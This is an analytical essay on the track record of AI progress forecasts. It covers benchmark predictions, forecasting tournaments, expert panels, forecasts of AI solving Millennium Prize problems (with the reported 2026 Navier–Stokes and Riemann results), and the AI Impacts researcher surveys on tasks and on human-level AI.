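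*Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* describes an hour that Steinhardt's research group spent in July 2022, after Minerva's score was public, making forecasts for June 2023. The lead time was again about a year, but the forecasts were much closer. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. Metaculus forecasters did slightly better, by Steinhardt's ranking. For MATH, Steinhardt had listed specific sources of improvement, such as larger models and better prompting. Most of these occurred, but he left out the effect of training larger models on more data. The year was also easier to forecast because the log-odds on MATH rose by only 0.8.

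Knowing the latest score helps only if forecasters use it. The Hypermind forecasters had until mid-August 2022, a month longer than Steinhardt, and still missed badly on MMLU. In July their median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two published models would already give 74.2%. OpenAI's GPT-4 then scored far above their whole range. Public results also lag behind what companies know. One participant in several of these contests sat out the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's result many months before the model's release.

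In January 2023 ChatGPT got a D on a midterm from a labour economics course taught by Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University. Caplan bet Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, that no AI would get As on five out of six such exams by January 2029. About two months later GPT-4 took the same midterm and got an A. One exam did not settle the bet, but Caplan had based a bet about the next six years on a model that would soon be outdated.

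Even when a forecast is about a numerical score, people can disagree about which results count. The paper that reported 69.6% on MATH also described a method that scored about ten points higher, but that result did not count because the method used training data that the rules excluded. In August 2023 a version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3%. One of the benchmark's developers objected to counting it because the competitions that the problems come from ban calculators, which make many of the problems much easier.

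### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. They made forecasts, tried to persuade one another and then revised their answers. Among other things, they forecast AI scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a benchmark of questions about long passages of text. They also forecast when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for secondary-school students. The table shows the probabilities that the two groups assigned to the actual outcomes.

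| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four surprises were in the same direction. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 under the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 under the experts'. They were not independent, but the chance of all four still cannot exceed the smallest of the separate probabilities, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. This is fairly strong evidence that the superforecasters expected too little from AI, and weaker evidence that the experts did.

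General scepticism about technology does not explain the underestimates, because the same people expected too much of climate technology. Superforecasters predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Minerva appeared during the tournament. Steinhardt reports that in the first round, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. Minerva had already reached 50% or was about to, depending on when each person answered. The AI experts gave much higher forecasts in that round, and their final median for 2024 was 80%. Steinhardt suggests that they may have done better simply because they had heard about Minerva in time.

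The Olympiad forecasts moved less. After the news about MATH, Metaculus forecasters expected a gold medal in about seven years instead of about ten, but it took three. This may have been hard to forecast partly because there was no series of scores to extrapolate. Forecasters could infer some progress towards Olympiad problems from a MATH score, but not how far away a gold medal was.

Across all 38 questions that had resolved by 2025, individual participants did no better than the simple rules of predicting no change or extrapolating the trend. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

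This result is weaker evidence about AI than it may seem. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which the Forecasting Research Institute thinks is partly why the simple rules did well. A no-change rule applied to MATH in the summer of 2022 would have predicted either 7% or 50% for 2024, depending on the week it was applied. Trend extrapolation would have been similarly unstable, because including Minerva's score changes the slope enormously.

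### Forecasts for 2025, one year ahead

At the end of 2024, people were arguing over whether AI progress was stalling. In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people forecast the best scores at the end of 2025 on several benchmarks related to AI research. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 during that time, and AI Digest later added o3's scores to the reference figures that respondents saw.

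| Benchmark | Tasks | Score at opening | After o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported problems in real Python software | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers | 24.5% | No new score | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics problems | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

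RE-Bench, from the evaluation group METR, uses a different scale, on which 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is a baseline set by human experts. The maximum average over the seven tasks is about 1.82. Some respondents forecast more than that, probably because they had not checked the maximum. The result of 1.13, from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, covers only five of the tasks, and other models might have scored higher if anyone had tested them.

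The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and the other two were off by 7 and 13 points. The median forecast for a fifth benchmark, made up of cybersecurity tasks, was 20 points too low. The AI Digest respondents did much better than Hypermind's forecasters did on MATH over a similar lead time.

The timing of o3 explains much of this. Between the opening of the AI Digest survey and the end of 2025, the best FrontierMath score rose by 3.5 in log-odds. The jump from 2% to 24% with o3 accounted for 2.7 of that, so anyone who answered after its announcement had to foresee only the remaining 0.8. The 2021 forecasters answered before the big jump in scores, whereas many of the survey's respondents could still take o3 into account. It is unclear how many did, because the median pools all the answers and some people still reasoned from the older scores.

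The respondents were also an unusual group. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI found that this half gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected HLMI later. Even in a year of fast progress, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, with those who expected HLMI later doing slightly better. Someone may expect HLMI late because they think benchmarks will improve slowly, or because they think high scores mean little for real work. A person's forecast of general capability is therefore a poor guide to what they will predict about a test.

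SWE-Bench Verified is the only benchmark in the table on which respondents predicted too high a score. Some argued that scores follow an S-curve and usually saturate quickly once they reach the steep part. Others pointed out that AI companies train hard for this benchmark. From a starting score of 71.7%, the median forecast implied a gain of 1.06 in log-odds, but the actual gain was 0.51. Flawed questions probably do not explain the shortfall. Epoch AI puts the error rate at 5–10%, and models had collectively solved 87% of the problems, though no single model had solved that many. The S-curve alone was not enough to predict how quickly scores would rise near the top.

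With so few questions, luck matters too. Epoch AI first recorded a result of 66.3% on OSWorld and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast error. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes AI Digest's repeat of the exercise for 2026. Those forecasts resolve at the end of December.

### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute set up a panel to record the views of the kinds of people governments usually consult, rather than those of readers of an AI newsletter. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail. Since June 2025, the institute has surveyed the panel about once a month, asking five or six questions each time. In the first three rounds, 339 experts answered at least once, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers.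 Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

Before answering, respondents see the resolution criteria and any past figures. For a benchmark score, they give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles, so that the institute can score their uncertainty as well as their best guess. It pays experts $2,000 a year for full participation, plus prizes for accuracy based on scoring rules that, like the Brier score, reward people for stating what they believe. Experts spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey. Murphy and colleagues also compared the respondents with everyone invited. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of those invited, while staff of leading AI companies made up 8% of respondents but 18% of those invited. Weighting the answers to correct for these differences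 made little difference to the results.

In the first round, in summer 2025, the median expert predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public predicted 50%. Only 23% of experts expected saturation, which the panel defined as a score of at least 90%, by then. Todd reports that the score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, has revised the problem set, so the earliest and latest scores are not strictly comparable. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems, which is another reason for caution when one of its models sets the record.

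The panel's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro went out of date even faster. In a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on this benchmark's hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd gives 53% as the best score at the end of 2025.

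These percentages are based on only 15 problems, as a reader of the institute's report pointed out, so each problem is worth almost seven points. When the panel answered, each of the top four models had solved exactly one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved those three and two more. The forecast was still far too low, but some of the apparent leap came from one model solving problems that different models could already solve.

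Measured in log-odds, the panel expected almost the same rate of progress on the two benchmarks. Going from o3's 24% on FrontierMath at the end of 2024 to the 75% the experts forecast for the end of 2030 takes a gain of just under 0.4 a year, as does going from one problem in 15 on LiveCodeBench Pro to 33% five years later. On MATH, the actual gain had averaged 1.6 a year, so if the experts had the S-curve in mind, they expected a much slower one.

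Misjudging the pace of progress causes larger forecast errors at longer lead times, because the mistake adds up each year. Suppose a score stands at 7%, and the forecaster expects it to gain 0.4 a year in log-odds when the true gain is 1.6. After one year the forecast is 10% and the score is 27%. After four years the forecast is 27% and the score is 98%. A panel forecasting for 2030 will therefore make larger errors than readers forecasting for next December, even if both misjudge the pace equally.

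Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, has published a scoring of several personal forecasts, which Todd calls rushed. Todd predicted that AI systems would reach 32% on FrontierMath and 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, and says the FrontierMath forecast was higher than most people's. AI systems had passed both figures by the end of 2025. The FrontierMath forecast is odd because respondents to the AI Digest survey, who had several months' less information than Todd, had expected 40% a year earlier, by the end of 2025.

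Todd gives two main reasons for the errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Todd reports that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then became more accurate.

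More recent rounds of the panel have continued the pattern, at least in part. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026, while the survey was still open, a new model came close to the experts' median end-of-year forecast for METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. But these early checks are a biased sample of the panel's forecasts, because a forecast for 2030 can be shown to be too low before 2030 but not shown to be right.

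FrontierMath scores give a rough idea of how much each of Todd's two mistakes mattered. Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2025 extended the rise from 2% in November 2024 to 40.7%. Adding percentage points at the same rate gives 67% by the end of September 2026, while adding log-odds gives 89%. If the forecaster instead treats o3's jump as a one-off and starts from its score of 24% in December 2024, percentage points give 53% and log-odds give 55%. The choice of scale therefore changes the projection by 22 points if the trend includes the o3 jump and by two if it doesn't. Including the jump raises the log-odds projection by 34 points. The actual score of 94% was higher than all four projections, so progress in 2026 was faster even than a trend that included the o3 jump.

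## Famous open problems in mathematics: a clear target without a trend

Forecasters can extrapolate FrontierMath scores because a model can solve some of the problems and fail on the rest. A famous open problem is either solved or unsolved, and nobody can say whether a failed attempt was 10% or 90% of the way there. Solving one is among the most exactly defined AI milestones, but the lack of partial scores makes it very hard to predict when that will happen.

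The Millennium Prize Problems are the best-known example. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. By July 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002. The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether flows described by the standard equations for fluid motion always stay smooth or can break down. Its official formulation lists two statements of each kind, and a proof of any one of the four settles the question. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns a function that describes how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians have stated the hypothesis in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

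### The forecasts and their wordings

According to Todd, the median estimate in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an unsolved problem of this kind in about 2054. The expert panel that Murphy and colleagues describe answered a similar question in summer 2025. Its median forecasts were 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. Todd gave 7% by December 2027, presumably on the same question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year.

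The panel's question has the loosest wording, since AI has only to "solve or substantially assist". For a yes, the Clay Mathematics Institute must report that AI found a solution, or that people found one and testify that AI helped substantially. A majority of five specialists must also agree that the AI's part was original, important and unlikely without AI. The strictest wording is in Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, the median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

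Converting each forecast into the constant yearly chance that would produce it makes forecasts with different deadlines comparable. A probability *p* over *T* years corresponds to a yearly chance of 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*T*), so the panel's 20% over about 5.4 years is equivalent to 4% a year.

| Forecast | What AI had to do | Stated probability | Constant yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Solve | 50% by about 2054 | 2% |
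| Expert panel, summer 2025 | Solve or substantially assist | 10% by end of 2027 | 4% |
| Expert panel, summer 2025 | Solve or substantially assist | 20% by end of 2030 | 4% |
| Expert panel, summer 2025 | Solve or substantially assist | 60% by end of 2040 | 6% |
| Todd, 2025 | Solve or substantially assist | 7% by end of 2027 | 3% |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | Solve independently and publish in a journal | 26.5% before 2030 | 8% |
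| Top forecasters, summer 2026 | Solve | 5% by end of 2026 | 10% |

The wording seems to have mattered less than the date of the forecast. Metaculus forecasters gave their strict question a higher yearly chance than the panel gave its loose one, perhaps because the Metaculus forecasters had seen almost another year of progress.

The 2025 forecasts are also close to the historical rate. One Millennium problem has been solved in 25 years, a rate of 4% per year, so the panel gave AI about the same chance of solving one as human mathematicians have had. The experts may not have reasoned this way, but without a trend they had little else to start from. A single past solution is very weak evidence, though, and it came from a period when AI could not compete. Low forecasts also do well every year until the event happens. On an earlier Metaculus question from clearthis and Caracoa, *Will an AI system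 solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, 73 forecasters gave a 1% chance of a solution before July 2025, and no AI system solved one by then.

### Two solutions in eleven weeks

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a solution by an internal AI system in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. The system proved that a fluid starting at rest and pushed by a smooth external force can form a shrinking vortex whose speed grows without limit in finite time, while its energy stays finite. This proves both official statements that say flows can break down.

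OpenAI had been training the underlying model only since 28 August. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, its staff set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones and on some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve one of the easier problems, a question similar to Navier–Stokes but about fluids without viscosity. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. A group of about 10,000 agents found the solution on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. Writing the proof in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

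On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis discovered with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's.

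Checking the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks. Experts had already vetted the Lean statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, two separate tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several independent programs accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all 175,187 modules of the code passed.

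The researchers' median was therefore about 28 years too late. The forecast of 5% for 2026 gets a Brier score of 0.90. If the panel's questions resolve to yes, its 10% for 2027 will get 0.81 and its 60% for 2040 will get 0.16. The same people gave both forecasts at the same time, so a good score on a distant deadline can hide a large error in timing.

Even so, the panel's question for 2027 could still resolve to no. It will do so by default if Clay has made no credible report, and Todd expects formal validation of the Navier–Stokes result to take perhaps several years. The Metaculus question also refers to an AI "operating independently", which hardly describes the Riemann proof. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes Alpöge's statement about finding the proof "working with Claude". *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*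 (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The Navier–Stokes solution comes closer, but OpenAI's staff chose where to concentrate the agents and passed useful ideas between groups. *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (European Mathematical Society, 2026) describes the solution as the output of mathematicians and AI models working together. The target therefore defined the mathematics exactly but not what counts as AI solving it.

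### The gap that forecasters expected

Todd attributes the 7% to not expecting FrontierMath scores to rise so fast and to expecting a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea.

The panel's forecasts give a rough idea of how much each mistake contributed to the error. Its median forecast for FrontierMath was a score of 75% by the end of 2030. It put the chance of a Millennium solution at 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A straight line between those two figures reaches 50% in mid-2038, so the panel in effect expected a solution about seven and a half years after the FrontierMath score reached 75%. The score passed 75% at some point in 2026, and the Navier–Stokes solution came in September of that year. The error was nearly twelve years, of which between four and five came from underestimating the benchmark's pace and about seven from overestimating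 the gap. This split is only approximate, since the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

It was reasonable to expect some gap. A doctoral student might spend several days on a FrontierMath problem, and each problem is known to have a solution. Mathematicians had worked on Navier–Stokes for about 90 years. Early results on open problems were also modest. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a 2025 test of Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. The system slightly improved the best known solutions to 23, matched them on 36 and fell short on the rest. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician who helped run the test, thought an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months.

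The gap was probably smaller than it looked because companies could put thousands of agents on one problem for days, which no mathematics department can do, and because a computer can check a proof even when nobody knows the answer in advance. The agent in The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) suggested proof strategies and used Lean to check each step. By May 2026 it had solved nine open problems posed by Paul Erdős and proved 44 other conjectures. But these explanations come from hindsight, and in 2025 a forecaster could have used the same facts to justify a gap of one year about as well as a gap of five.

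### Could FrontierMath have given the date?

A forecaster relying on FrontierMath in January 2026 would have projected that the log-odds trend would reach 90% in October 2026 if it included the o3 jump, but not until spring 2029 if it didn't.

The forecaster would then have to convert a benchmark score into a date for solving a Millennium problem. If a solution came as soon as scores reached 90%, the dates for 90% would also be the dates for a solution. With the panel's gap of seven and a half years after 75%, the two trends give the turn of 2034 and the middle of 2035. The same scores therefore support dates almost nine years apart, and they give no basis for choosing between the gaps. FrontierMath was still a good reason to raise the probability of a solution. Someone who gave even odds to each trend and to each gap would have put about 25% on a solution by the end of 2026. That forecast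 still rates a solution by then as less likely than not, but it is five times what top forecasters gave half a year later, and its Brier score is 0.56 instead of 0.90.

Results on easier open problems were more direct evidence, but most of them came late. Even the Riemann hypothesis seemed to have a measure of partial progress. The hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros of Riemann's zeta function lie on a single line, and mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but raised this lower bound to 67.2%.

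Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That was a fair reading of the mathematics, because the share is a long-run proportion of infinitely many zeros. Even a proven share of 100% would allow exceptions, and one exception would make the hypothesis false. But for a forecaster, the result was evidence about what Claude could do. It had greatly improved a bound that specialists had worked on for decades, and the full proof came three months later.

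A more direct sign came in October, when Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that AI had proved a weaker version of the hypothesis, which says that the zeros all keep at least some fixed distance from the edges of the strip where they can occur. The proof of the full hypothesis followed a month later. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that, one week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035. They had by then seen AI solve Navier–Stokes, but they could reasonably have thought that OpenAI's agents had tried every open Millennium problem and solved the one that happened to suit them. In that case, the Navier–Stokes result would be weaker evidence about any particular problem on the list.

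No outsider could have fully predicted the timing because, as with chess and Go, it depended partly on when a company decided to try. When the top forecasters gave their 5%, OpenAI had not yet started training the model that solved Navier–Stokes, and its staff began the attempt because of a rumour.

### Who came closer

Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who predicted AI's success on open problems. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called it "pure fantasy". Schmidt was clearly closer than Marcus. Schmidt's reasoning is harder to judge, because Todd reports neither an argument nor a probability. The forecast may simply have been an optimistic guess that came close because progress was fast.

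Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had given a more specific reason for optimism in January 2025. He said that the company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and might need a year or a year and a half. Panel members with high forecasts often cited this statement, while those with low forecasts mostly ignored it or discounted it as company talk. OpenAI solved the problem about two months after that period ended. Hassabis was right about the problem and nearly right about the date, and he based his forecast on work in progress. But he was forecasting DeepMind's own success, and OpenAI's result doesn't show that DeepMind was as close as he thought.

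## Surveys that asked the same researchers about tasks and about human-level AI

The research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, each time asking about dozens of separate tasks as well as human-level AI. The forecast that AI would solve a Millennium problem in about 2054 comes from this series. The surveys are the closest thing to a controlled comparison of the two kinds of forecast, because people from one pool made both at the same time. The task forecasts from 2016 held up reasonably well until 2023, but some of the distant ones have since proved decades too late. The forecasts of human-level AI can't be checked yet, but they differ by decades depending on the wording of the question.

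### The samples and the questions

AI Impacts sends its surveys to everyone it can reach who has recently published at leading AI venues. It used two conferences in 2016 and 2022, and six venues in 2023. The surveys had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, while the response rate fell from 21% to 17% and then 15%. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", covers the December 2024 survey.

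AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that, to avoid a skewed sample, the 2023 invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and the organisers paid people to take part. People who took their first degree in Asia were still 84% as likely as average to respond, and they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 11 years earlier than everyone else. A fully representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

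The 2016 list had 32 tasks, including folding laundry, winning at poker and writing a bestseller. The 2023 list had 39. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-funded labs could get AI to do it within a year, whether or not any lab chooses to. In 2023 each person received four tasks at random, so each task got about 250 estimates.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that asked about human-level AI in two ways. The first question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires machines to outdo people at every task. The second is about full automation of labour, which arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and at lower cost than human workers. Both questions include instructions to ignore work where being human is an advantage, such as jury service, and to "think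 feasibility, not adoption". In 2023, 1,714 people answered the first question and 774 answered the second.

### From three answers to a date

Half of the respondents see three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and fill in the number of years until each. The other half see three dates, such as 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, and fill in the probabilities. Each person therefore supplies three points on a curve of probability over time. The analysts fit a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with one number for its shape and another for its scale, to each person's points. They then average everyone's probabilities for each future year, and the headline date is the year the average reaches 50%.

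Suppose a researcher in 2023 gives high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance within five years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma curve with shape 1.5 and scale 16.5 years fits closely, giving 10%, 51% and 89%. A colleague expects it to take five times as long, with a 50% chance after 100 years. After 20 years their probabilities are 51% and 8%, which average 29%. After 40 years they are 82% and 19%, and the average reaches 50%. The headline date for a 50% chance is therefore about 2063, although one researcher said 2043 and the other 2123.

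The analysts could have averaged the years instead, but a few respondents gave enormous numbers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that the mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years.

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers to see how much these choices matter. A gamma curve often cannot pass through all three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve showed 99.98%. Even so, replacing the gamma curves with ones that fit exactly barely changed the combined result. Taking the median probability for each year instead of the mean changed it more, mainly for the early and late dates, because the median gives less weight to respondents whose answers are far from the rest. Adamczewski prefers the median but has very low confidence that it is an improvement.

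The largest change comes from treating HLMI and full automation as one question. The median of the pooled answers gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. For HLMI alone, the 50% date is 2047. The experts disagreed widely. A quarter gave automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

### How the 2016 task forecasts scored

Levermore (2023) scored the 32 task forecasts from 2016 about six and a half years after the survey. The survey counted a task as feasible if a lab could do it within a year, so Levermore compared what AI had publicly achieved by February 2023 with the forecasts for five and a half years ahead. Levermore counted ten tasks that AI had done, while the forecasts had implied about nine. The median forecasts got a Brier score of 0.21. Multiplying every forecast wait by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.27, and dividing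 every wait by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29.

Levermore rounded each forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%, usually downwards. This left 24 tasks at 10%, of which AI had done six, and seven at 50%, of which it had done three. The only task at 90% was poker, which AI had also done. The score is therefore

$$\frac{6(0.81) + 18(0.01) + 7(0.25) + 1(0.01)}{32} \approx 0.21$$

Someone who gave all 32 tasks the same 29% chance, roughly the share that the researchers expected AI to master, would have scored 0.215, almost the same as the researchers. The researchers were right about how many tasks AI would master, but their score is weak evidence that they knew which ones. Levermore was more positive, because randomly reassigning the forecasts among the tasks gave a worse score of 0.31. But random reassignment puts some of the higher probabilities on the wrong tasks, so it is easier to beat than a flat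 guess. Levermore also points out that the rounding penalises the researchers unfairly.

Alexander graded the same forecasts in June 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, and called their accuracy "mind-boggling". Alexander counted six tasks for which the researchers' 50% dates were too early and six for which they were too late. The researchers had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and Alexander judged that it did so that year.

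Levermore did not count the essay as done. Counting it would raise the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.24, because the researchers had given it only a 10% chance, after rounding. Alexander counts two other tasks, transcribing speech and making a new video of a scene from a different angle, as done in the table for the 2016 survey but not in the one for 2022. Levermore's 90% range for the number of tasks done was seven to 15. If all the doubtful cases were tasks with a 10% forecast, the score could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.34. Although the tasks were specific, the survey lacked the detailed resolution criteria that would have settled such cases.

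Researchers' forecasts for the same list were much worse in 2022. An AI system had already beaten champions at poker in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 expected this in 2027. Three months after the survey closed, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which by Alexander's account met five more of the milestones. The researchers had expected those to take between four and ten years. The correlation between the order in which they expected AI to achieve the tasks and the actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2.

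Alexander found nine tasks that AI did earlier than the 2022 forecasts and none that it did later. That comparison is one-sided because the earliest median date was 2024, so no forecast could have proved too early by June 2023. The mistakes about tasks AI had already done are harder to excuse, although some respondents may have assumed that a survey about the future would not include such tasks.

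The dates look like rough guesses. In 2016 the median answer was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 tasks. In 2022 it was exactly five years for 16 of them, including poker and the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. A round number can still be a good forecast, but half of such a varied list is unlikely to have been the same number of years away.

### The task list in 2026

Mathematics has since produced the largest errors. In 2016 the median researcher expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 2066, and in 2022 the median forecast was 2037. The Navier–Stokes solution and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean that AI had reached that level by autumn 2026 at the latest, 40 years before the first date and 11 before the second. The 2016 forecast for matching the top competitors in the Putnam competition was 2051. Systems that won Olympiad gold in 2025 and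 have now proved the Riemann hypothesis could very probably do this, so that forecast was probably at least 25 years too late.

Levermore's good score could not reflect these errors, because both forecasts still looked right in early 2023. Only four of the 32 tasks had a 2016 median of 20 years or more, including the two in mathematics. The same researchers who got the number of near-term successes about right made errors of decades on tasks they thought were far away, even though those forecasts were also specific.

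Ten years have now passed since researchers put 15 of the tasks ten years away. If their forecasts were well calibrated, AI should now be able to do about seven or eight of them. Alexander's table for the 2016 survey listed six as done by June 2023, including writing simple Python programs and answering open-ended factual questions. The others include producing a top-40 song, assembling any Lego set and beating the best humans in a 5 km race. Two more successes would be consistent with good calibration on this group, while five or six more would mean that the researchers had been too cautious.

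In 2016, researchers gave a median of eight and a half years, or about 2024, for AI to defeat the best Go players after training on only as many games as a top human has played, about 50,000. People later left out the limit on training games and misread the forecast as a failure to foresee AlphaGo, which had already beaten Lee Sedol in March 2016, some months before the survey. Neither Levermore nor Alexander counted the milestone as met. By 2022 the median had moved to 2032.

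### Two dates for nearly the same event

In all three surveys, the researchers predicted that full automation of labour would arrive about 70 to 100 years after HLMI. Yet it should arrive no later than HLMI, or very soon after it. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Difference |
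|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Most people see only the earlier date, which is the one for HLMI. The post *2022 AI expert survey results* gave 37 years until HLMI and acknowledged that leaving out full automation biased the figure. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or full automation. Six of these gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

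Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the difference, but they describe several ways the questions differ. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Before the question on full automation, respondents estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers will be automated, then name an occupation they think will be among the last. This may bring obstacles to mind. Respondents may also think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or ignore the instruction and imagine employers replacing their staff.

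Even specialists have misread the question in this last way. Sarma and colleagues write that full automation "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", but the survey's respondents were told the opposite.

Another change of wording has a large effect on HLMI alone. In 2023, the combined 50% date was 17 years away for people who gave years for fixed probabilities, and 34 years away for those who gave probabilities for fixed years. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they average the two groups with equal weight, which gives the headline date of 2047.

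The forecast date for HLMI also moved between surveys. It came forward by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years in the 14 months to autumn 2023, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. The date for full automation came forward by 48 years. But the dates for the 32 tasks on both lists came forward by only one year on average, and 11 of them moved later.

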